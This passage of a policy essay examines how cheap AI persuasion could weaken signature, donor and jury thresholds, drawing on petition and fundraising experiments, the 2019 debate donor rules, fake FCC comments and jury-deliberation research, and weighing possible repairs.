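Hackenburg and colleagues also divided participants by how strongly they had supported the petition before the conversation. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not been supporters, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who had. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it in advance, so another team should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

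### Persuaded people and people who already agreed

If the result holds up, the AI mostly mobilised people who already liked the Woodland Trust's petition, getting them to fill in the form. Signatures gained this way would still be evidence of prior sympathy, and a cause with few sympathisers would gain little.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conversation raises the signing rate by 30 percentage points among people who already support a cause and by 5 points among everyone else. For a popular cause with 60 percent support, the average gain is 20 points, which is about the size of the second experiment's effect. For a fringe cause with 5 percent support, it is about 6 points. If a conversation costs $2.64, each extra signature costs about $13 for the popular cause and $42 for the fringe cause. If the AI worked equally well on supporters and everyone else, the cost per extra signature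 would be the same for both causes.

The finding is also a reason for caution about the debating experiments, in which AI won over nearly half of the opponents. A person who moves from opposing a policy to mildly favouring it in a survey may still decline to sign anything.

However, a signature count would mean something different even if campaigns only mobilised people who already agreed with them. The 874,641 signatures California requires equal only about 4 percent of its registered voters. A campaign that gets one in five of its sympathisers to sign needs about 4.4 million sympathisers to qualify, while one that gets four in five needs about 1.1 million. Officials would see the same number of signatures in both cases, although the first cause has four times as many sympathisers.

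Nobody has tested any of this on a cause with very little support. All the petitions in these experiments came from established groups, and a request to protect trees angers few people. A proposal to outlaw fishing might get a different response, even from people who care about the welfare of pigs.

### What an extra signature would cost

The experiments make it possible to estimate the price of a signature won by AI:

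**cost per extra signature = cost per conversation / increase in the share who sign**

Chen and colleagues, whose advertising trial is described above, spent about $0.05 per conversation on computing, or $2.64 including the advertisements and a $1 gift card. With a gain of 19.7 points, each extra signature cost about $0.25 in computing alone ($0.05 / 0.197) and about $13.40 in total ($2.64 / 0.197). The total is close to the $15 that campaigns were paying in California.

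| Assumption | Computing only | Including advertisements and gift card |
|---|---|---|
| 19.7-point gain | $0.25 | $13.40 |
| 12.8-point gain, as in the first experiment | $0.39 | $20.63 |
| 19.7-point gain, but a quarter of signatures are invalid | $0.34 | $17.87 |
| 19.7-point gain, but only one in four of these people goes on to sign on paper | $1.02 | $53.60 |
| All signatures counted, if 20 percent would have signed anyway | $0.13 | $6.65 |

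The row about paper matters most at present. The British petitions needed only a few clicks, but most American states require a signature in ink, often with a circulator watching. A voter who has been talking to a chatbot at home has to print a form or find a circulator, and many who intend to will never do it. The one-in-four rate is a guess, but if it is right, AI would be worse value than a circulator outside a supermarket. If a state accepted electronic signatures, it would remove most of this difficulty and lose much of its protection.

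The price falls in the last row because a threshold counts every valid signature, whereas the experiments measured only the extra signatures, beyond those people would have given after an unrelated chat. If 20 percent of listeners would have signed without persuasion, the AI gets signatures from 39.7 percent, and the average price falls by half. Street circulators also charge for all signatures, including those of people who needed no persuasion, so $6.65 is the better comparison on this point.

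The calculation also combines an effect measured among Prolific users with a cost measured among people who tap on an advertisement. The Prolific users had agreed to take a survey and may be more patient. If only half of the gain remained among people who tap on an advertisement, every price in the table would rise, and those in the first four rows would double. California also forbids paying people to sign, so offering a $1 gift card for a conversation that ends with a petition would invite a lawsuit. Chen and colleagues' advertisements without the gift card brought in conversations at $3.68 each, which works out to $18.68 per extra signature.

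Campaigns could instead give the AI's advice to circulators on the street, who already have the passer-by's attention and the paper petition. But a circulator can hold only about eight seven-minute conversations an hour, which would yield between three and four signatures if 39.7 percent of people sign. A circulator who makes a 30-second request to 60 people an hour, and gets a yes from one in ten, collects six. A better opening line would therefore help more than a long argument, even an excellent one.

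Almost all of the $13.40 is the cost of attention, so free computing would hardly lower it.

### Signatures and comments without a person behind them

Forgers don't need to get voters' attention. A collector who is paid by the signature can earn more in an evening of forging signatures from a list of names than in a day of asking people at a railway station. In September 2024, Swiss newspapers reported that paid collectors were suspected of forging thousands of signatures for national initiatives, and federal prosecutors were already investigating. A Swiss initiative needs 100,000 signatures in 18 months, and campaigns had been buying them from commercial firms, as American campaigns do.

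Counts that nobody checks are even easier to inflate. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign financed by the broadband industry produced 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to them. One college student who supported net neutrality submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

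None of this required AI or persuasion. The FCC is supposed to weigh the arguments in comments rather than their number, but both sides still thought a large number was worth paying or working for.

A 2025 case is harder to classify. Southern California's air-quality regulator considered rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters, and received more than 20,000 comments against them through CiviClick, an advocacy company that uses AI. Its board narrowly rejected the rules. According to the Los Angeles Times, the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the people named on the comments, and at least three said they knew nothing about the comments submitted in their names.

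If a resident dislikes the rules and approves a letter that an AI has drafted, the comment is genuine and the AI has only helped with the writing. If an AI first talks the resident into opposing the rules, that is persuasion. If the resident never heard of the letter, it is false participation. A regulator can't tell these three letters apart by reading them. The regulator could expose the false one by writing to the people named on the letters, but the other two residents would both confirm that they meant what they sent.

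### Repairs

#### Higher thresholds

If a legislature thinks too many petitions are qualifying, it can require more signatures. This would limit what mobilisation can achieve, because a cause that only 4 percent of voters sympathise with cannot reach a threshold of 8 percent, however often its sympathisers are reminded to sign.

Raising the signature requirement works badly against better persuasion. In the first section's example, better persuasion cut the fringe cause's cost of gathering 100,000 signatures from $10 million to $500,000, or $5 each. To bring that cost back to $10 million, the state would have to require 2 million signatures. The popular cause, which used to pay $1 million, would then pay about $6.7 million. Meeting the requirement would again be expensive, but the requirement would still do little to separate the two causes.

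#### Geographic spread

Some states require signatures from many districts, a sensible check that prevents voters in one city from putting a question to the whole state by themselves. The requirement also raises costs, because circulators collect signatures more slowly where fewer people live, as Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure signature costs, 2026* notes. In Colorado, Fenberg blames it for leaving the process almost exclusively to well-financed groups. A chatbot can talk to a rancher as cheaply as to a student in Denver, so cheap persuasion would make the requirement easier to meet but no better at detecting signers who had been persuaded.

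#### Limits on payment

Under *Meyer v. Grant*, states can't ban paid petition circulators, but some forbid paying them by the signature. Federal appeals courts have upheld Oregon's ban and struck down Ohio's. An hourly wage gives circulators less reason to forge names or pester people. Ballotpedia expects such bans to raise costs, since paying by the signature is probably efficient. However, Oregon's two initiatives in 2024 cost $13.39 per required signature, slightly below the national average. These bans would not restrict AI persuasion, because software isn't paid by the signature, and they might make it more attractive by comparison.

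A direct limit on persuasion would be much harder to defend in court. In a later case about circulators, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor quoted *Meyer v. Grant*'s description of a circulator's approach as "interactive communication concerning political change". That also describes what a campaign's chatbot does. Courts have yet to decide how far First Amendment protection extends to software, but a campaign that used a chatbot could argue strongly that it was choosing how to speak.

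#### Automated checking

Arizona tried a powerful version of this through its courts in 2026. The Protect Education Act, which would have restricted the state's school vouchers, needed 255,949 signatures, and its supporters submitted more than 421,000. Officials threw out defective sheets, sent a random 5 percent of the remaining signatures to the counties, and found 75 percent of the sample valid. That implied about 293,000 valid signatures, about 37,000 more than required.

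Opponents then checked the petition with the help of Signafide, a company whose software flags suspect signatures for people to review. In *A ballot measure killing machine*, Ludden (2026) reports that the work took 1,300 reviewers and tens of thousands of hours. A co-founder of Signafide, who was also a lawyer challenging the measure, said that there are about 40 grounds for disqualifying a signature and that the case could not have been won without the company. In August, the state's Supreme Court kept the measure off the ballot.

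Signafide usually charges about $1.50 per signature, or roughly $600,000 for the whole petition. Before legal fees, that is about $16 for each of the 37,000 surplus signatures, close to the price of collecting one. An opponent with money can therefore use the checking rules much as a sponsor uses paid circulators.

Many of the 40 grounds for rejecting a signature concern paperwork, so a signature can fail even though a real voter gave it willingly. Automated checking catches forgeries and mistakes, but not persuasion. If persuasion were cheap, a campaign could also collect more surplus signatures to protect itself against rejections.

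#### Raising the bar at the vote

Legislatures have recently focused on the election itself. Of eight measures about the initiative process on state ballots in 2026, seven would add requirements, according to Ballotpedia's *At least eight ballot measures in 2026 will address state initiative* (2026). Several would require some measures to win at least 60 percent of the vote. But in August, 80 percent of Missouri voters rejected a proposal that would have required citizen-initiated constitutional amendments to win in every congressional district.

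A stricter requirement for passing a measure doesn't reduce the number of measures on the ballot, but it applies months after people sign the petition, when most of the effect of a persuasive conversation has probably worn off.

#### Asking again

A state could apply the same idea to signatures. It could write to each signer two or three months later, enclose the official summary, and count only those who confirm. Forged names would drop out, because the letters would go to the people whose names were used. Many signers who had agreed only during the conversation would drop out too. The state would have to lower the threshold, since many real supporters would ignore the letter.

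| Repair | Effect on forgery | Effect on persuaded signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Forgers need more names | Costs more, but barely separates popular causes from fringe ones |
| Geographic spread | Forgers need names from more places | Little |
| No payment per signature | Less reason to forge | None on AI |
| Automated checking | Strong | None |
| 60 percent approval at the vote | None | Makes a short-lived change of mind less useful |
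| Confirmation after a delay | Strong | Removes those whose support has faded |

Some states already let people withdraw their signatures. In 2018, opponents of a Utah initiative on how parties choose their candidates kept it off the ballot by persuading enough signers in a few districts to withdraw. A confirmation letter would offer everyone who signed that choice, but a campaign with an inexpensive and tireless persuader could call every signer the day before the letter arrived.

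## Fundraising and donor thresholds

Giving money costs a supporter something, whereas signing a petition takes only a few seconds. A donation is therefore better evidence that someone cares about a cause, although some people give just to end an awkward conversation. Fundraising also has a protection that petitions lack, because a charity has to pay for asking out of what it raises:

**money left for the cause, per person asked = share who give × average gift − cost of asking**

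If 5 percent of the people asked give an average of $20, and asking each person costs 60 cents, the cause keeps 40 cents per person asked. If only 2 percent give, it loses 20 cents per person, and asking more people increases the loss.

Real fundraising drives can raise little more than they cost. For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent solicitors to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. Some collected for a respected local children's hospital and others for an out-of-state charity that few residents knew. After costs, the hospital drive raised 24 cents per household and the other drive raised nothing.

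A cause that few people will pay for can't keep raising money this way unless someone values having the donors more than the money they give. Rules based on the number of donors give political candidates a reason to do so.

### What a one-dollar donor costs

In 2019 the Democratic National Committee began using donor numbers to decide who could take part in its presidential primary debates. Its chair, Tom Perez, said the aim was to give small donors a bigger voice, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Anyone who gave at least $1 counted as a donor. Candidates could enter the first debates with 65,000 donors or 1 percent support in three approved polls. For September they needed both 130,000 donors and 2 percent in four polls, and for December the donor requirement rose to 200,000.

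Candidates were soon paying far more than $1 to recruit a donor who gave $1. When the DNC announced the 130,000-donor threshold, two campaigns said digital vendors were quoting them $40 or more per new donor, according to a news report excerpted on Election Law Blog. AdExchanger's *Democrats Are Flooding Facebook With Ads* reported that by August campaigns were offering vendors and platforms $50 to $200 per donor, citing four people who knew about the deals.

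The rule also changed what campaigns talked about. CNN's *How debate rules are shaping 2020 candidate spending* (2019) found that eight major candidates spent more than half of their Facebook budgets over two months on advertisements that mentioned "debate" or "stage". These advertisements asked people to help a candidate meet the requirement rather than to support the candidate's policies.

Some of this spending did reach real sympathisers. Julián Castro, a former housing secretary, won praise for discussing immigration in the June debate. His campaign then advertised to people who had clicked on clips of that discussion, and spent nearly $600,000 on Facebook in about a week. Two days later it announced it had reached 130,000 donors, according to BloombergQuint's *Facebook Is Big Winner in Democrats’ 2020 Presidential Debates*.

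The cost per donor is harder to estimate for Tom Steyer, a billionaire who entered the race in July. In *Billionaire Tom Steyer -- making up for lost time -- dwarfs other 2020 contenders* (Pezenik and Kim, 2019), his rival Steve Bullock called Steyer's advertising "a $10 million purchase of 130,000 donors", or about $77 each. Steyer's campaign replied that fewer than half of his donations came from advertising. The Week's *Tom Steyer has beaten some other top Democrats* later estimated $238 per donor, based on 200,000 donors and the $47.6 million of his own money that Steyer had put in by the end of September. That figure is too high, because much of the money went on television advertisements meant to win votes.

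Steyer's donors gave just over $2 million in his first quarter, according to his campaign's *Third Quarter FEC Filing Shows Tom Steyer 2020 Campaign Raised $2M* (2019). That is about 4 cents for every dollar he put in himself. A charity with that return would have closed, but Steyer was spending money to qualify for the debates.

Competition for donors raised advertising prices for everyone. Brian O'Grady, whose firm worked for another candidate, told AdExchanger that all 20 candidates were pursuing the same two or three million people, and that prices had shot up since March. One liberal advocacy group stopped advertising for donors around debates because it couldn't afford to compete.

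### Burgum's gift cards

The Republican National Committee required candidates in its first debate of 2023 to have 40,000 donors, including at least 200 in each of 20 states, and 1 percent support in polls. Doug Burgum, the billionaire governor of North Dakota, was polling just below 1 percent. Michigan Public's *Doug Burgum is offering $20 to people donating $1 to his campaign* (2023) reports that he offered a $20 gift card to each of the first 50,000 people who gave his campaign at least $1.

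Burgum's offer to donors could have cost him up to $1 million. It helped him get into the first two debates, according to MPR News (2023). Nearly $15 million of the roughly $18 million his campaign raised was a loan from Burgum himself, KFGO reported from the campaign's filings. At least three candidates had offered donors incentives, according to Gigafact's *Are Republican presidential candidates offering financial incentives to campaign donors* (2023).

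Michael Kang, a law professor, told Michigan Public he was concerned that the gift cards broke the federal ban on straw donors, people who give money that somebody else supplies or repays. The Federal Election Commission declined to comment on whether the offer was legal.

In *Buying Campaign Contributions as a Hack*, Schneier thought Burgum's offer of a $20 gift card for a $1 donation was a good idea, since it bought donors directly with money he could have spent on mail or advertisements. The $20 was half the lowest price per donor that vendors had quoted Democrats four years earlier, although Burgum also had to pay to publicise the offer. Paying people isn't persuasion as the word is used here, but the gift cards indicate how expensive persuasion was, because Burgum found it cheaper to give strangers $20 than to convince them to donate $1.

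AI could make persuading donors cheaper than giving them gift cards. In the unpaid advertising trial described earlier, each conversation with a chatbot cost $3.68. If more than about 18 percent of the people in these conversations gave $1, each donor would cost less than a $20 gift card, and the candidate would not have to worry about the straw-donor law. If half of them gave, 40,000 donors would cost about $294,000, which many candidates who aren't billionaires could afford.

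The Democrats' polling requirement was a better obstacle than the donor threshold. Steyer reached 130,000 donors in time for the September debate but missed the polling requirement, as Mother Jones' *$12 Million Couldn't Buy Tom Steyer a Spot in the Democratic Debate* (2019) reports. A campaign can find 130,000 donors by asking enough people, but it doesn't choose whom pollsters contact. Advertising can still raise a candidate's poll numbers, though. Steyer had spent heavily on television in the states that vote first, and he qualified for the October debate.

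### Public money for small donors

New York City uses small donations to decide which candidates get public money. The NYC Campaign Finance Board describes candidates who qualify as having "achieved a threshold level of public support". Under the rules in the Board's *2025 Citywide Elections*, a candidate for mayor needed at least 1,000 contributors and $250,000, counting only the first $250 from each city resident. The city then added $8 for every $1 of those contributions, up to $2,000 per contributor.

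If candidates must raise a minimum amount of money as well as reach a number of contributors, they can't qualify by collecting just one dollar from each of the required contributors. The average donation to Steyer was $12. A mayoral candidate whose contributors gave that much on average would need nearly 21,000 of them to reach $250,000.

But once a candidate qualifies, matching money makes expensive fundraising worthwhile. Suppose a campaign spends $50 to find someone who gives $10. It would lose $40 without matching funds, but with another $80 from the city it comes out $40 ahead. Until the campaign reaches the limit on its public funds, the cost of asking protects the public less.

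Cheaper ways of finding donors can also help candidates who couldn't afford the old ones. Kara Eastman, who ran for Congress in Nebraska in 2018, had a popular platform but struggled to find donors. Her campaign hired Grassroots Analytics, a company that located likely donors across the country, such as Democrats who were social workers. She raised close to $400,000 and won her primary, according to The Intercept (2019). The company mostly found people who already agreed with her, so their donations were evidence of real support, though much of it came from outside her district.

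### An AI that asks for money

As part of their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could raise real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

The 2,888 participants each received a £1 bonus and had a text conversation. Those in the persuasion groups talked to either a canvasser or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which, for a median of 10 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues had told Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. A control group discussed a neutral subject with an AI. Everyone then chose how much of the £1 to give to Save the Children.

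People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio between the two is uncertain, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well established. (Some reports, such as Clark, in *Import AI 462*, give a lead of 10.8 pence, from an earlier version of the paper.)

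The AI outperformed the canvassers more on gift size than on the number of donors. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and the average gift among donors was 12.9 pence higher. A rule that counts donors would reflect only the difference in the share who gave.

Typing may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since much of this kind of fundraising happens face to face. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, so the canvassers' warmth didn't come through in text.

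Linch objects that the experiment's results are overstated, because the donations were fractions of a pound and people may decide differently about larger sums. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the stakes as low. The money was a bonus participants had just received, and giving it away took a few clicks. The objection is strong for a charity that depends on monthly gifts of £10.

It is weaker for a debate requirement, because a candidate trying to qualify wants tiny gifts from strangers, which is what the experiment measured. A real donor would still have to enter card details and an address, and many people would give up at that point.

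The experiment also leaves out the cost of finding people to talk to. At $3.68 a conversation, a charity would lose money on each one, since nobody could give more than £1. On the charity's own website, where visitors have already arrived, a few pence of computing might bring in another 21 pence in donations.

About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave returning participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on what people gave. This fading protects donors less than it protects elections, because the charity already has the first gift. But it limits how much AI can raise for charities that rely on repeat donations.

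### Avoiding the request

People often go out of their way to avoid being asked for money. In the Chicago experiment, DellaVigna and colleagues left some households a flyer announcing the hour a solicitor would visit the next day. Others got a flyer with a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

| | No flyer | Flyer | Flyer with a box to opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that opened the door | 41% | about 37% | about 32% |
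| Households that gave, local hospital | 7% | about the same | about 5% |
| Households that gave, out-of-state charity | 5% | about the same | about 3% |

Almost all the lost donations were $10 or less. People who wanted to give but disliked visitors could have donated by mail or online, but only one household in the experiment did. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that refusing the local hospital's solicitor felt as bad as losing about $3.80, and that half of the donors would have preferred not to meet the solicitor.

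Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017), in *Avoiding the Ask*, found similar behaviour outside a supermarket near Boston. Salvation Army bell ringers stood at one or both of the main doors and either rang in silence or looked at shoppers and said "please give today". Speaking raised donations by 45 to 69 percent. But when only one door had a bell ringer, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door went in or out another way to avoid the spoken request. Since total donations still rose, the people who did walk past the bell ringer must have given at more than twice the usual rate.

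The researchers overlooked a side door to the supermarket and ran only 16 blocks of the experiment, but a later replication also found avoidance, which makes the result more credible. Andreoni and colleagues think many of those who avoided the bell ringer were generous people, not selfish ones, who knew they would find it hard to refuse.

Neither experiment tested what happens when people receive more and more appeals, but avoidance would probably increase. Suppose that setting up a filter for unwanted calls and messages takes $20 worth of effort, and each refusal causes $3.80 worth of discomfort. The filter is then worth setting up for someone who expects to refuse at least six requests. Refusing a chatbot is probably less uncomfortable than refusing a person on the doorstep, so the number might be much higher. In a summary for Oxford University Press (2012), DellaVigna and his co-authors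 likewise expected their findings to apply less to low-pressure appeals such as mail.

A filter would also block appeals that its owner might have welcomed. If people who avoid a request rarely give in another way, as in Chicago, each new fundraiser who drives people to install filters reduces what other fundraisers can raise.

Some people give repeatedly instead of avoiding the requests. The Los Angeles Times (2024) described a woman who responded to many political texts and emails by giving about 12 times a day, usually around $20. Between January 2023 and the 2024 election, she made at least 8,300 donations worth $166,000. More than 13,500 Americans averaged at least one donation a day. As other people start ignoring the requests, fundraisers have more reason to concentrate on donors like these.

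### New gifts and diverted ones

Research suggests that fundraising appeals create some new giving, so easier persuasion could increase total donations as well as change which charities receive them. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) found that major fundraising appeals increased donations to the charity making the appeal, with no matching fall later. Other charities received some donations earlier than usual and then received less, so the appeals mainly changed when they received money. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2022), Smith advised charities to keep up their fundraising efforts after a major appeal.

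*Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?* tested ordinary online advertising by showing Save the Children videos on Facebook in German postal codes chosen at random from almost 8,000. It then compared actual donations by postal code rather than clicks. The videos increased donations to Save the Children but diverted some money from similar charities.

Even if most of the money is new, charities can spend too much on competing for the rest. Suppose an appeal costs $70 and raises $100, of which $60 is new and $40 would have gone to other charities. A charity gains $30 by running it. If every charity runs one, each also loses $40 to the others on average, and ends up $10 worse off than if none had.

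If cheap persuasion cut the cost of the appeal to $20, each charity would come out $40 ahead. But the 2019 primaries suggest that competition for attention could push the cost back up. The share of donations that is new money would probably also fall as appeals multiplied, because donors have limited incomes. The research on major appeals can't settle this, because it covers periods when most charities were not making one at the same time.

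### Small charities and frauds

The out-of-state charity in Chicago raised nothing after paying its solicitors, although about 1 household in 20 gave. It would have made money if asking had cost less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with better-funded ones. A charity for a rare disease, for example, might gain more than a famous children's hospital.

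Frauds would gain in the same way. In the example at the start of this section, an appeal that 2 percent of people answered lost 20 cents per person. If the cost of asking fell from 60 cents to 5 cents, the same appeal would make 35 cents per person, whether the money went to patients or to a thief. The cost of asking stops appeals that too few people answer, but a false story can be more moving than a true one. The experiments on political persuasion also found that people are poor at noticing when an AI's claims are false.

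A large telephone fraud used to need many callers, any of whom might refuse to lie or might report it to the police. An AI removes that obstacle, but the fraudsters still have to collect the money, so banks and payment companies can trace and freeze suspicious accounts.

Verifying political donors is already difficult. The Associated Press examined more than 200 of Donald Trump's donors who lived abroad and found only two whose American citizenship his campaign had listed as "verified", according to PBS. Straw donors and foreign donors who pose as ordinary supporters are a form of false participation. Better identity checks would help against them, but would not address cases where an AI persuades a citizen to donate.

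### Repairs

A party or city can require a larger donation. New York City counts only contributors who give at least $10, according to Blueprints for Democracy. People are less likely to give $10 than $1 to get rid of an advertisement, but a minimum also excludes some poorer supporters. AI might make a minimum less effective, since in the donation experiment it was especially good at increasing the size of donations. A minimum also wouldn't stop candidates from offering donors gift cards. A candidate willing to give a $20 card for a $1 donation could give a $30 card for a $10 donation at almost the same net cost, so preventing this depends on the law against reimbursing donors.

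New York also requires contributors to confirm that they are giving voluntarily (NYC Campaign Finance Board, 2025). This may deter straw donors, but someone persuaded by an AI can truthfully confirm it.

A cooling-off period, which gives donors time to take their money back, would probably do little if they had to remember to ask for it, since cancelling takes effort and the sums are often small. A party could instead count only people who give twice, at least two months apart. If the donation experiment is a guide, people who gave only because of one good conversation would be no more likely than anyone else to give again. But new candidates would have to wait. Steyer, who entered the race in July, would have had almost no chance of qualifying for a debate in September. Two months would also be too long for a charity responding to an earthquake.

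Letting people opt out of requests has the best evidence behind it. In Chicago, the opt-out box on the flyer mostly eliminated small gifts, while gifts of more than $10 rose slightly, possibly by chance. DellaVigna and colleagues argue that giving people a choice could benefit both sides, because those who want to give may make a point of being at home, and their larger gifts could make up for the small ones lost. A charity would also save the cost of visiting people who would rather not be asked. That saving would shrink if asking cost almost nothing, so fundraisers would have less reason to offer the choice voluntarily.

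An opt-out or limit for each sender would not have helped the woman who gave 12 times a day much, because she was hearing from many campaigns. A limit would have to apply across all of them. For example, a payment company that handles gifts to many candidates could pause the process after a donor's third gift of the day and show the donor's total for the year. Donors who wanted to give $166,000 could continue, and those who had lost count would see how much they had given before giving more.

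## Jury deliberation

Jurors can't walk away from a persuader, so courts protect them mainly with explicit rules. Most of those rules would still work if persuasion took little money or effort.

Before a trial, the judge and lawyers question potential jurors and dismiss those who seem biased. During the trial, the judge excludes evidence that is unreliable or likely to inflame jurors more than it informs them, and each side's advocate can answer the other's. Jurors may not discuss the case with outsiders or research it themselves, because neither side could rebut what they learned. Courts have traditionally told jurors not to discuss the evidence even with one another until the trial ends. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarises research by Kerr and Jung (2018), who found that early discussion can bias verdicts.

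Jurors then deliberate in secret. According to *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), University of Chicago researchers caused a public outcry in 1955 by taping several federal juries, and the federal government and most states responded by banning access to the jury room. Secrecy lets jurors speak freely. It also makes it hard for lawyers to learn which arguments changed a vote and use that to improve their arguments.

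Unanimity is the last protection in American criminal trials. By 2020, one juror could block a conviction in federal court and 48 states, but Louisiana and Oregon allowed convictions on ten votes out of 12. Evangelisto Ramos received a life sentence without parole even though two jurors had voted to acquit him (Equal Justice Initiative, *Supreme Court Holds Jury Verdicts Must Be Unanimous in Criminal Cases*, 2020). The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by six to three and held that every state must require a unanimous verdict for conviction of a serious offence (SCOTUSblog, *Ramos v. Louisiana*).

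### What money can buy

None of these rules limits how much each side spends on persuasion. A rich client can hire better lawyers, pay consultants to advise on which jurors to dismiss, try to shape news coverage before the trial, and rehearse the case in front of mock jurors. The Jury Expert, a journal for trial consultants, suggests using mock trials to decide how much money to ask for. Jurors tend to start from the figure a lawyer names and adjust it too little, but they disregard a figure that seems absurd, so a lawyer benefits from knowing how large a figure jurors will take seriously.

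Expensive presentations can still fail. In one experiment reviewed by Devine and colleagues, a painstaking computer animation of a car accident had no effect on mock jurors' views about fault or damages. Another researcher analysed interviews with 152 jurors from California death-penalty cases and found that professional experts were the witnesses most likely to hurt their own side, often because jurors saw them as hired guns.

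It is hard to measure how much a good lawyer matters, because defendants with more money or stronger cases may end up with different lawyers. Philadelphia's courts created a natural experiment in April 1993, when a clerk began assigning every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the city's public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the others. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared 480 defendants assigned to public defenders with 2,677 assigned to private lawyers.

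Some defendants changed lawyers after this assignment. At formal arraignment, public defenders represented 59 percent of the defendants assigned to them and 16 percent of those assigned a private lawyer, a gap of 44 percentage points before rounding. Anderson and Heaton therefore divided the difference in outcomes between the two groups by 0.44. For example, 26.2 percent of those assigned a private lawyer got life sentences, compared with 19.5 percent of those assigned a public defender. Dividing this 6.7-point difference by 0.44 gives an estimated reduction of about 15 points from having a public defender, or 16 after adjusting for the defendants' ages, records and charges.

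| Outcome | Defendants assigned a private lawyer | Estimated effect of a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 4 points lower, possibly by chance |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years shorter |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 21 points higher |

Public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19 percent (11 percentage points), life sentences by 62 percent and expected time in prison by 24 percent. The evidence is weakest for murder convictions. The unadjusted estimate is 5 points, which could be due to chance, and the adjusted 11-point estimate is not statistically significant after a standard correction for testing many outcomes.

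Low pay probably explains much of the difference. An appointed lawyer whose case went to trial received a flat $2,000 for all preparation and the first half-day in court. Lawyers in comparable federal cases spent a median of 436 hours preparing, and for that many hours Philadelphia's fee would have come to less than $5 an hour. The public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs and could call on investigators.

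Anderson and Heaton's results therefore don't measure eloquence alone. Public defenders' clients were about as likely as the other defendants to be convicted of something, but they pleaded guilty much more often, probably to lesser charges that spared them a life sentence. Public defenders may have done their most valuable persuading with their own clients. They may also have had an advantage at trial. In 89 cases with two defendants, one with each kind of lawyer, 25 of the public defenders' clients were acquitted of all charges, compared with 16 of the others, though a gap that small could be chance.

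### From the first ballot to the verdict

Jurors have to decide how to begin deliberating. In a 1983 study of mock juries, 28 percent voted immediately and then argued about the verdict, 35 percent went through the evidence before voting, and the rest mixed the two approaches.

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials for *The American Jury* (1966) and found that the verdict matched the majority on the first ballot more than 90 percent of the time. Later studies, including many with mock juries, found much the same. A lawyer who has won over most of the jury by the end of closing arguments has therefore usually won the case. Deliberation may still be useful, since the evidence that convinced most jurors at the start may also convince the rest.

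A majority for acquittal is more likely to prevail than an equally large majority for conviction. MacCoun and Kerr (1988) combined 12 studies and found that juries acquitted 94 percent of the time when two-thirds of the jurors initially favoured acquittal, but convicted only 67 percent of the time when two-thirds initially favoured conviction. The standard of proof plausibly explains the difference, because jurors who favour acquittal only have to raise a reasonable doubt.

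Devine and colleagues updated this work by counting verdicts for each starting split. These are their results for 12-person juries:

| Jurors for conviction at the start | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 86 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 11 | 25 | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 10 | 17 | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| 9 | 27 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| 8 | 17 | 29% | 18% | 53% |
| 7 | 24 | 8% | 21% | 71% |
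| 6 | 38 | 24% | 39% | 37% |
| 5 | 21 | 5% | 67% | 29% |

A lone dissenter hardly ever wins. Of the 25 juries that started with 11 votes for conviction, 23 convicted, two failed to agree and none acquitted. An ally helps a great deal. In an experiment by Kameda and Sugimori (1995), six-person mock juries that began split four to two usually chose the death penalty. When the jurors first talked in two groups of three, with both dissenters in the same group, the juries never chose death and generally failed to agree.

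Real juries may be less lenient than these figures suggest, because most of the data come from mock trials. Kalven and Zeisel found that five of ten evenly split juries convicted, and a later field study found that 71 percent of 24 such juries did. In *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?* (2012), Kerr and MacCoun replied that the field researchers' coding of their data may have hidden the pull toward acquittal. That pull also doesn't help all defendants equally. In *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation* (1990), MacCoun reported a mock-jury experiment in which discussion moved jurors toward acquitting an attractive defendant but not an unattractive one.

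### Winning all twelve

Requiring a unanimous verdict makes it much harder to win over a jury, but a near-perfect persuader could still usually succeed. If a prosecutor has a 90 percent chance of persuading each juror, and each juror decides independently, the chance of persuading all 12 is 0.9¹², or 28 percent. Under the old Louisiana rule, which required only ten votes, the chance of winning would be 89 percent. If the chance of persuading each juror rose to 99 percent, the prosecutor would persuade all 12 about 89 percent of the time.

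Jurors don't decide independently, however. They hear the same evidence and the same speeches, so an argument that persuades one will probably persuade others. Suppose the prosecutor has a 99 percent chance of persuading each juror in the stronger half of cases and an 81 percent chance in the weaker half. The average chance per juror is still 90 percent, but the prosecutor now persuades all 12 jurors in 48 percent of cases.

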